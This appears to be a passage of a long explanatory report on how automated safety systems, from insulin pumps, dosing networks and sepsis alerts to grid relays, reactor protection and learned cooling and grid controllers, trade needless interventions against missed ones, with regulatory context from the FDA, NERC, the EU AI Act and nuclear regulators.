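In trials, automated insulin delivery greatly reduced the time patients' blood glucose was too high and slightly reduced the time it was too low. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, combined ten randomised trials covering 786 people. Time in the target range rose by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day, nearly all of it from less time too high. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that in children aged two to five, time in range rose from 57 to 69 per cent with automated delivery and from 55 to 56 per cent with standard care.

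Low blood sugar was already uncommon, so there was less to gain. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools trials of one widely used system and finds that the system cut time below 70 mg/dL by 0.42 percentage points, about six minutes a day. The effect was clear only at night, when people can't look after themselves.

*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of 26 adults on dialysis. Their blood glucose was in the target range 53 per cent of the time with automated insulin delivery and 38 per cent without it. It was too low 0.1 per cent of the time with automation and 0.2 per cent without. The only severe episode of low blood glucose during the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running.

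These systems reduced both errors at once because better control changes how often the patient gets into trouble in the first place.

The evidence on suspension-only insulin pumps is more one-sided. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* lists 11 studies with 1,130 participants, ten of them randomised. Seven of the eight that reported main results used low blood sugar as their primary outcome, so they were designed to measure missed emergencies better than the harm from needless suspensions. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave other support to three more.

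### What the US regulator asks for

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the requirements for software that commands an insulin pump. The maker must provide clinical data from the kinds of people who will use the controller and show that treatment stays safe when the sensor or pump loses its connection. The controller must log its commands, alarms and malfunctions. The maker must also document how its risk controls affect "essential performance", which comes close to requiring an account of how much usefulness is lost to safety. Controllers that can only suspend and resume insulin have their own FDA category.

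The rule sets no maximum for low blood sugar, high blood sugar or needless insulin suspensions, and it repeatedly leaves the FDA to determine what data are appropriate. But the labelling must describe how often severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study, so a doctor can compare harm from too much insulin with harm from too little. Buyers of cars with automatic emergency braking get no comparable pair of figures.

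### Learned and verified dosing

A controller trained on one patient may fail on another. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight training methods designed to respect a safety limit. They trained each controller on a single simulated patient for each age group and type of diabetes, then tested it on other simulated patients. With seven of the methods, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth performed poorly on all patients. Manufacturers would not train on just one patient, so the drop probably overstates the problem.

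They then added a shield that forecasts the next two hours for each of the controller's preferred actions and discourages those that look dangerous. In simulated type 2 patients with pumps, the shield raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for two of the better methods. A monitor with fixed rules, modelled on commercial suspension systems, often made control worse. Its large corrections for high glucose caused low glucose, and the food it then recommended sent glucose back up.

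The shield treats 80 mg/dL as the lower limit for glucose, which leaves a safety margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 only one time in 20, an action the shield permits will keep glucose above 70 at least 95 per cent of the time. An unannounced meal or acute stress can break this assumption. The researchers also had to switch off the forecasts when glucose was between 60 and 80, because small errors there made the shield recommend snacks repeatedly. In that range, where a low is closest, the system relies on the controller until glucose falls to 60, when a fixed rule blocks all insulin.

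The shield did worse than fixed rules with the poorest controllers because it mostly chooses among actions the controller already favours. Terrosi and colleagues found the same dependence between driver and monitor in cars.

Other researchers want proof that a controller is safe. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and Das, 2026) describes a controller that needs no model of the individual patient and keeps glucose in a set range, provided that meals and estimation errors stay within stated bounds. The guarantee therefore depends on how much patients choose to eat.

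In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) proved that a neural network follows a safety rule when it doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection. Every 12 hours the network picks a dose from the drug level in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Under the rule, the current level plus the highest rise the next dose can cause must never exceed the toxic limit. If the limit is 20 units and the level is 12, the next dose may raise it by at most 8. Each dose peaks before the next one is due, so the level is always at or below the limit when the network picks again, and the same argument covers a treatment of any length. One program checked that the network obeys the rule, and another checked that the rule is enough to keep the level within the limit.

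The proof covers only one of the two errors. A network that always gave only a trace of the drug would pass it but leave the infection untreated, like the car that always brakes. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they meant it to demonstrate the method.

Their model of the body is also simple. It assumes that each patient clears the drug at a known, constant rate, but a very ill patient's kidneys can fail during treatment. It also describes a drug that patients swallow, whereas hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

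### Warning of sepsis

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent rise in deaths. Many American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, their electronic records supplier, to score every patient's risk of sepsis and alert staff.

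The first version was a well-known disappointment. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model flagged 18 per cent of the stays but caught only 33 per cent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its flags were correct.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

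| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who had sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Patients without sepsis whom the model flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case arising within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The revised model beat the old one at every site. At Michigan, these figures imply that it flagged about 19 per cent of patients, nearly the same share as in 2021, and caught 60 per cent of cases, up from 33 per cent. Its flags were barely more likely to be correct, partly because sepsis was rarer in the new data.

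The improvement is smaller than it looks. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the study left out those who developed sepsis before they had one. These patients made up 30 per cent of all cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there. The two studies also defined sepsis differently.

The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

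How researchers count alerts also greatly affects how accurate a model appears. If a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and sepsis begins on Thursday, a count by patient treats the alert as correct, even though the nurse who came on Monday found nothing. By that count, Wong and colleagues' model flagged 4 to 8 patients for each case it caught. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, the model gave 21 to 35 alerts per case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies count by patient, which makes models look better.

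### Do the warnings save lives?

Yaseen Arabi and colleagues measured deaths, which Wong and colleagues did not, in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025), a trial with about 60,000 patients in five Saudi hospitals. Wards switched on the alerts in random order. The alerts used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, without machine learning. After adjustment, patients on wards with alerts were 15 per cent less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. They also had more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often follows antibiotics, which may be a side effect of acting on more alarms.

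Even Epic's first model seems to have helped when hospitals organised a response around it. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth sent its alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors in the emergency department. Patients with sepsis got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours without the alerts.

These results suggest that the response matters at least as much as the model's accuracy. Nobody has yet shown in a randomised trial that the revised Epic model reduces deaths, and its better accuracy is not enough to show that it does.

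### When to alert and when to act

A rough calculation shows why hospitals put up with so many false alerts. Suppose that 10 per cent of sepsis patients die, and that treating them an hour sooner cuts this death rate by a relative 4 per cent, or 0.4 percentage points. Treating 250 patients an hour sooner then saves one life. If one flagged patient in five has sepsis, staff must check 1,250 patients to find them. At ten minutes a check, that is about 200 hours of work per life saved, which is little by medical standards. The estimate overstates the benefit of the alerts, since doctors would have spotted many of these patients without one.

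If the system ordered antibiotics itself whenever it flagged someone, the same 1,250 flags would lead to 1,000 people getting drugs they didn't need. The results would include allergic reactions, kidney damage and resistant bacteria. A false alert wastes a few minutes, but unnecessary treatment does much more harm, so under the threshold formula treatment should require a much higher probability of sepsis than an alert.

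But the calculation assumes that people respond to alerts, and they often don't. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that 99 per cent of the monitor alarms on the ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer she took to answer the next. Because of this effect, known as alarm fatigue, each false alert slows the response to later ones as well as wasting ten minutes.

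Clinicians can respond to most of a warning system's alerts. When Johns Hopkins researchers introduced TREWS, a sepsis warning system, in five hospitals, clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of its alerts and confirmed 38 per cent of those.

Alert fatigue can make a stricter threshold the better choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose a ward has ten sepsis cases a month. A sensitive setting catches nine of them but also produces 300 false alerts, and staff act on 30 per cent of alerts. A stricter setting catches six with 30 false alerts, and staff act on 80 per cent. The sensitive setting then helps 2.7 patients a month and the stricter one helps 4.8. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining ones would be no more accurate.

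Insulin pumps suspend insulin automatically partly because people often sleep through warnings of low glucose. In one study of 40 people with glucose sensors, 71 per cent did not react to the alarm while they slept. Suspending insulin is also milder and easier to reverse than giving antibiotics. A pump can therefore reasonably act at a much lower probability than would justify automatic treatment of sepsis.

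### Devices that change after approval

A regulator approves one version of a medical device, but the device may later change because it learns or has to work with new parts. The FDA lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes they intend to make and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

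Medtronic's plan for its insulin software, described in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, covers new glucose sensors and pumps. A new sensor must meet minimum specifications. Medtronic then runs the software with that sensor on simulated patients, whose results must meet criteria set in advance. This tests the controller and its new sensor together, as Terrosi and colleagues wanted for a driver and its monitor, but its reliability depends on how well the simulated patients represent real ones.

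The plan does not let Medtronic retrain or redesign the algorithm. The main controller adapts to each wearer's changing needs, but by a fixed method that earlier clinical trials tested. In effect, the FDA approved the method rather than each adjustment it makes. In 2026 Medtronic wanted to widen the plan to let users transfer their treatment from one pump to another, and FDA's *Special 510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that this needed a new submission.

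Such a plan would suit driverless cars, whose makers now update their software without seeking approval. The difficulty is that retraining the driving software may change how the car behaves in any situation, whereas a new sensor is a narrow change with obvious tests.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. If a high-risk system keeps learning after approval, changes that the maker specified in advance don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't trigger a new assessment. The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it.

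Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review.

| Duties apply from | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk | Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency; safety components in road traffic control or in electricity, gas and water supply |
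| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that already need outside approval under EU product law | Most medical devices that use AI, such as a learned insulin controller |

A sepsis model would normally fall under the second date, because EU law treats software that guides diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. If a hospital also used it to decide who is seen first in an emergency department, the first date could apply. Neither date applies to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

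Once the duties apply, makers will have to state their system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The Act sets no limit on false alarms and leaves makers some choice over which measure of accuracy to report. For a sepsis model, a maker could report either 8 flagged patients per case or 35 alerts per case.

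## How is the balance struck in power grids and nuclear plants?

The power industry has weighed needless interventions against missed ones for much longer than carmakers have. Its usual tool is the protective relay, which monitors a line, transformer or generator and trips it (opens a circuit breaker to disconnect it) when the current or voltage indicates a fault. Most faults are short circuits, such as those caused by a tree falling on a line, and they can raise the current to many times its normal level and wreck equipment.

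Engineers call a relay dependable if it trips when it should, and secure if it doesn't trip when it shouldn't. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, also applies both terms to timing in *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010). Tripping too slowly is a failure of dependability, and tripping faster than designed is a failure of security.

An engineering paper from SEL, a relay manufacturer, states that no design can maximise both dependability and security, and that traditional designs favour dependability. One way to do so is to fit two relays and let either one open the breaker, like the either-sensor rule for cars.

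### What relays get wrong

North American grid companies must report relay errors to NERC every quarter and either fix the cause or explain why they won't. *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (Sticht, 2021) analysed the reports for 2016 to 2020.

| Error | Share of reported errors |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary trip while there was a fault somewhere else | 52% |
| Unnecessary trip with no fault | 43% |
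| Failure to trip | 3% |
| Trip that came too slowly | 1% |

Unnecessary trips outnumber missed and slow trips by about 21 to 1. This fits a preference for dependability, but relays also have far more chances to trip needlessly than to miss a fault.

Most trips are still correct. Relays in western North America operated 1,223 times in the last quarter of 2025 and made 53 errors, a rate of 4.3 per cent, according to the *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) from WECC, the region's reliability organisation. A car that brakes at a 1 in 1,000 chance of an emergency will usually brake when there is none. Relays are right much more often because faults are common and a short circuit usually looks very different from normal operation.

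Six of the 53 errors were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a fault. WECC treats these as more serious because the fault stays on the grid longer and relays further away have to clear it. Those relays usually disconnect more equipment than the nearest one would have.

Since 2024 NERC has also given each error an impact score based on the voltage, equipment, cause and type of error. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) lists a slow trip at a 345-kilovolt transformer as the worst in its region since 2020, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The score relies on rough assumptions, such as treating the loss of a 500-kilovolt line as worse than the loss of a 230-kilovolt one. But publishing these scores comes close to publishing the costs in the threshold formula, which no car company or regulator does.

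Wrong settings were the most common cause of error in the West in 2024, accounting for 41 per cent. Every error that year from wrong settings, faulty logic or poor design involved a programmable digital relay. WECC thinks this is mostly because such relays are now so widespread, but they also have more settings to get wrong.

### When a needless trip spreads

A needless trip usually does little harm, because operators try to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or generator, a rule called the N-1 criterion. If three identical lines that can each carry 1,000 megawatts (MW) are sharing 1,800 MW and one trips, the other two carry 900 MW each. If the three were sharing 2,400 MW, the other two would have to carry 1,200 MW each. Both would be overloaded, and once one of them tripped, the last would soon trip too.

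Relays helped cause the two largest blackouts in northeastern North America. The 1965 blackout, which affected about 30 million people, began when a relay with a faulty setting tripped a 230-kilovolt line. In 2003, when about 50 million people lost power, backup relays spread the failure by tripping heavily loaded lines.

These backup relays estimate how far away a fault is by dividing voltage by current. On a 345-kilovolt line, the voltage between each wire and the ground is about 199 kilovolts, so a normal current of 1,000 amps gives 199 ohms. If the current doubles and the voltage drops by a tenth, the estimate falls to 90 ohms. A relay that treats anything below 100 ohms as a distant fault would then trip, even though the line is only carrying a heavy load. Real relays also compare the timing of the voltage and the current, which helps distinguish a heavy load from a fault. NERC now wants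 settings that tolerate any load the grid should be able to carry, including temporary extremes.

A needless trip does much more harm on a stressed grid than on a safe one, so the best balance changes during the day. *Methodology for a Security-Dependability Adaptive Protection Scheme based on Data Mining* (2009), a Virginia Tech dissertation, proposed adjusting the balance with a decision tree, trained on examples to classify how stressed the grid is from measurements taken across it. *Practical Implementation of a Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme Using Decision Trees* tested the idea with a few measuring devices. When the grid is safe, any one of a group of relays can trip the line. When it is stressed, the relays have to vote. The decision tree never trips anything itself, and if it misclassifies a stressed grid as safe, the relays favour dependability, as they traditionally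 have.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

Generators help keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so the voltage rose whenever their output fell.

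| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect: 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect: 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
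| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

Each disconnection removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and tripped more plants. The grid lost synchronism with Europe 22 seconds after the Granada trip.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), called the first disconnections incorrect because the voltage was still within the range in which plants must stay connected. It had an interest in saying so, since it also concluded that its own equipment worked properly. But the European panel, led by experts from unaffected countries, found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that some plants had overvoltage limits below the required level, and that others tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips violated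 the requirements.

The panel also blamed Spain's rules, which let the voltage on the main grid reach 435 kilovolts but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. With so little room between the limits, even correctly set relays would have started to disconnect plants soon afterwards.

A plant owner also has reasons to set a relay more sensitively than the grid needs. Suppose that a needless trip costs the owner €1,000 in lost sales, while staying connected through a dangerous voltage causes €1 million in damage. The owner does best to trip the plant when the probability of damage exceeds about 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the grid is strained, and that any trip, necessary or not, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a blackout that costs €1 billion. This adds an expected cost of €100,000 to every trip, which raises the best threshold for society to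 about 1 in 10. The owner has no reason to use that threshold unless a rule requires it. Rules on how long plants must stay connected during high voltage serve this purpose, and the panel recommends stronger ones, particularly for small generators.

Spain and Portugal also had an emergency measure for the whole grid, which automatically disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest. It worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. It was meant for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so the measure was poorly suited to this emergency.

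A milder response might have been enough if it had come sooner. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain had shunt reactors for this purpose, but staff switched them on and off by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low.

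According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), several plant owners had no fault records to explain why their plants disconnected, so the investigating panel could not establish the cause of some disconnections.

### Shutting down a reactor

A nuclear reactor's protection system drops or drives control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. But the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of the reactor's full heat output. For a reactor that supplies 1,000 MW of electricity, that is roughly 180 MW of heat, so its cooling pumps must keep running. In 2011 the operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down correctly after an earthquake, but three of them melted down after the tsunami that followed cut the power to their cooling systems.

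Under its safety assessment principles, Britain's nuclear regulator generally won't accept a company's claim that a protection system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, after allowing for faults that disable several parts at once. For complex or novel systems, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. If a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year and its system failed once in 100,000 demands, it would fail to shut down once in 100,000 years of operation. Across the world's 400 or so power reactors, that would be about one failure every 250 years.

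A needless one-day shutdown of a 1,000 MW reactor costs $1.2 million in lost sales, assuming 24,000 megawatt-hours at $50 each. The shutdown also disturbs the plant and puts demands on the cooling systems, so it carries some risk of its own.

Many reactors balance the two errors by using four separate measuring channels and shutting down when any two detect danger. Suppose the channels err independently, at the same 1 in 1,000 rates as the sensors in the earlier voting example. The reactor then fails to shut down in an emergency only if at least three channels miss it. There are four possible groups of three, so the probability is about 4 × 0.001³, or 4 in a billion. A false shutdown takes two false alarms, and there are six possible pairs, so the probability is about 6 × 0.001², or 6 in a million.

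| Channels that must detect danger | Missed emergencies | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 1 in a trillion | 4 in 1,000 |
| Any two of four | 4 in a billion | 6 in a million |
| Any three of four | 6 in a million | 4 in a billion |

The two-out-of-four rule misses far fewer emergencies than the two-out-of-three voting proposed for cars, but causes only twice as many false activations. It also lets engineers take a channel out for testing while the reactor runs, because the remaining three can still use two-out-of-three voting.

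Shared causes of failure make these figures unreliable. If 1 per cent of each channel's misses come from something that disables all four, the reactor fails to shut down in at least one of every 100,000 emergencies, which is 2,500 times more often than the table shows. Extra channels of the same kind would not help, so engineers add a second shutdown system that works differently.

In February 1983 the protection system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey correctly signalled for a shutdown, but both breakers that should have released the control rods stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand within half a minute. Investigators then discovered that both breakers had also failed three days earlier without anyone noticing.

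The US nuclear regulator also discourages frequent interventions. A reactor with more than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation, about ten months, gets extra inspections. The count includes justified shutdowns, since a plant that often needs one has other problems. It also includes manual shutdowns, which could make operators hesitate to start one in a real emergency. Three in 7,000 hours is a loose limit today, but in 1980 a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year.

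### Cooling data centres

The best-known learned controller in energy runs cooling equipment in Google's data centres. In 2016 Google reported that operators had cut cooling energy by up to 40 per cent using settings recommended by neural networks from its DeepMind laboratory. In 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of many settings and chose the ones that would use the least energy within its safety limits.

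Google added several checks to the controller. The system discarded actions whose effects it couldn't predict with confidence. It checked the rest against limits the operators had written, and a separate control system at the data centre checked the chosen action again. Operators could take back control at any time, and the ordinary automatic controls would then run the cooling. Google also limited the system to a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability.

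By Google's own figures, the savings rose from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent in nine months. A later trial of a similar system at two commercial buildings saved about 9 and 13 per cent. The task suits a learned controller because buildings warm slowly and the old controls can take over without interrupting the cooling.

### Why a grid can't pull over

An electricity grid is a harder case, because supply must match demand at every moment. Disconnecting everything causes a blackout, and recovery is slow and uncertain. In 2025 some regions of Spain were without power for up to 16 hours, and several attempts to restart parts of the grid failed.

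The fallback for a learned grid controller must therefore be another controller that can keep the power on from whatever state the learned one leaves the grid in. This limits how much the learned controller can gain. Suppose it saves money by loading lines more heavily, and the conventional controller needs ten minutes to move generation elsewhere. If the load on a line can grow by 1 per cent of its capacity each minute, the conventional controller has to take over by the time the line reaches 90 per cent. Running the line at 98 per cent might be cheaper, but it could then overload before the conventional controller had moved enough generation.

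*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a safety layer for a neural network that picks actions such as switching equipment. Before each action takes effect, the layer simulates the grid one step ahead and rejects the action if any line would carry more than its limit. Because the layer enforces the safety limits, the network's training leaves them out and focuses on strategy.

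A rejected action does far less harm than a needless emergency stop, because the controller can try another one. But a network that has never learned the limits may propose many actions that the layer must reject. A one-step check also can't rule out an action that looks safe now but leaves no safe option ten minutes later, a problem that safe sets solve for cars. And sometimes every available action, including doing nothing, may overload a line.

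The Iberian blackout exposes another gap. Shortly before it, operators in Spain and France had reduced exports and reconnected lines to calm oscillations in the grid. This worked, but it also lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. A layer that checks only for overloaded lines would have allowed these measures. Engineers could easily add a voltage limit, but before April 2025 they might not have thought a voltage collapse of that kind worth checking for.

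Other researchers restrict when the learned controller may act. A controller that won a simulated grid competition in 2020 changed the grid's connections only when a line came close to its limit. This gives the controller fewer chances to make a mistake, but it means that the learned part works only in strained conditions, when mistakes matter most.

### What regulators accept

In 2024 the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They say that existing safety principles still apply, and that the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on how much it does without people and on what would happen if it failed. Under this approach, operators could use AI to search documents or predict when a pump will wear out, but would find it hard to justify letting it decide when to shut down a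 reactor.

Britain's limits on reliability claims suggest how hard it would be to prove that a learned safety system is reliable enough. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands takes about 300,000 realistic test emergencies without a failure. A simulator could supply them, but retraining the network would call the result into question. A company could instead claim less than one failure in 1,000 demands, which takes about 3,000 tests, and rely on a separate conventional system for the rest of the required reliability. The learned system would then add little unless it detected some emergencies that the conventional one missed.

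No reactor is publicly known to rely on a machine-learning system to trigger a shutdown. Reactor protection systems compare measurements such as pressure and neutron levels with limits that engineers set in advance, and most grid relays work in a similar way.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act describes high-risk safety components in the electricity supply as parts that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the system to function. A learned relay would probably qualify, but a learned controller that ran the grid from day to day might not, even though its mistakes could also cause a blackout.

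NERC's reporting duty covers every relay on the main North American grid, whatever method it uses. If a relay that uses machine learning tripped needlessly, engineers would therefore have to find the cause and plan a fix. This could be a serious obstacle, because they can correct a wrong setting in an ordinary relay but may not be able to tell why a neural network tripped a healthy line. WECC is already particularly concerned about unexplained errors, which made up 6 per cent of its region's total in 2024, because they may recur under the same conditions.
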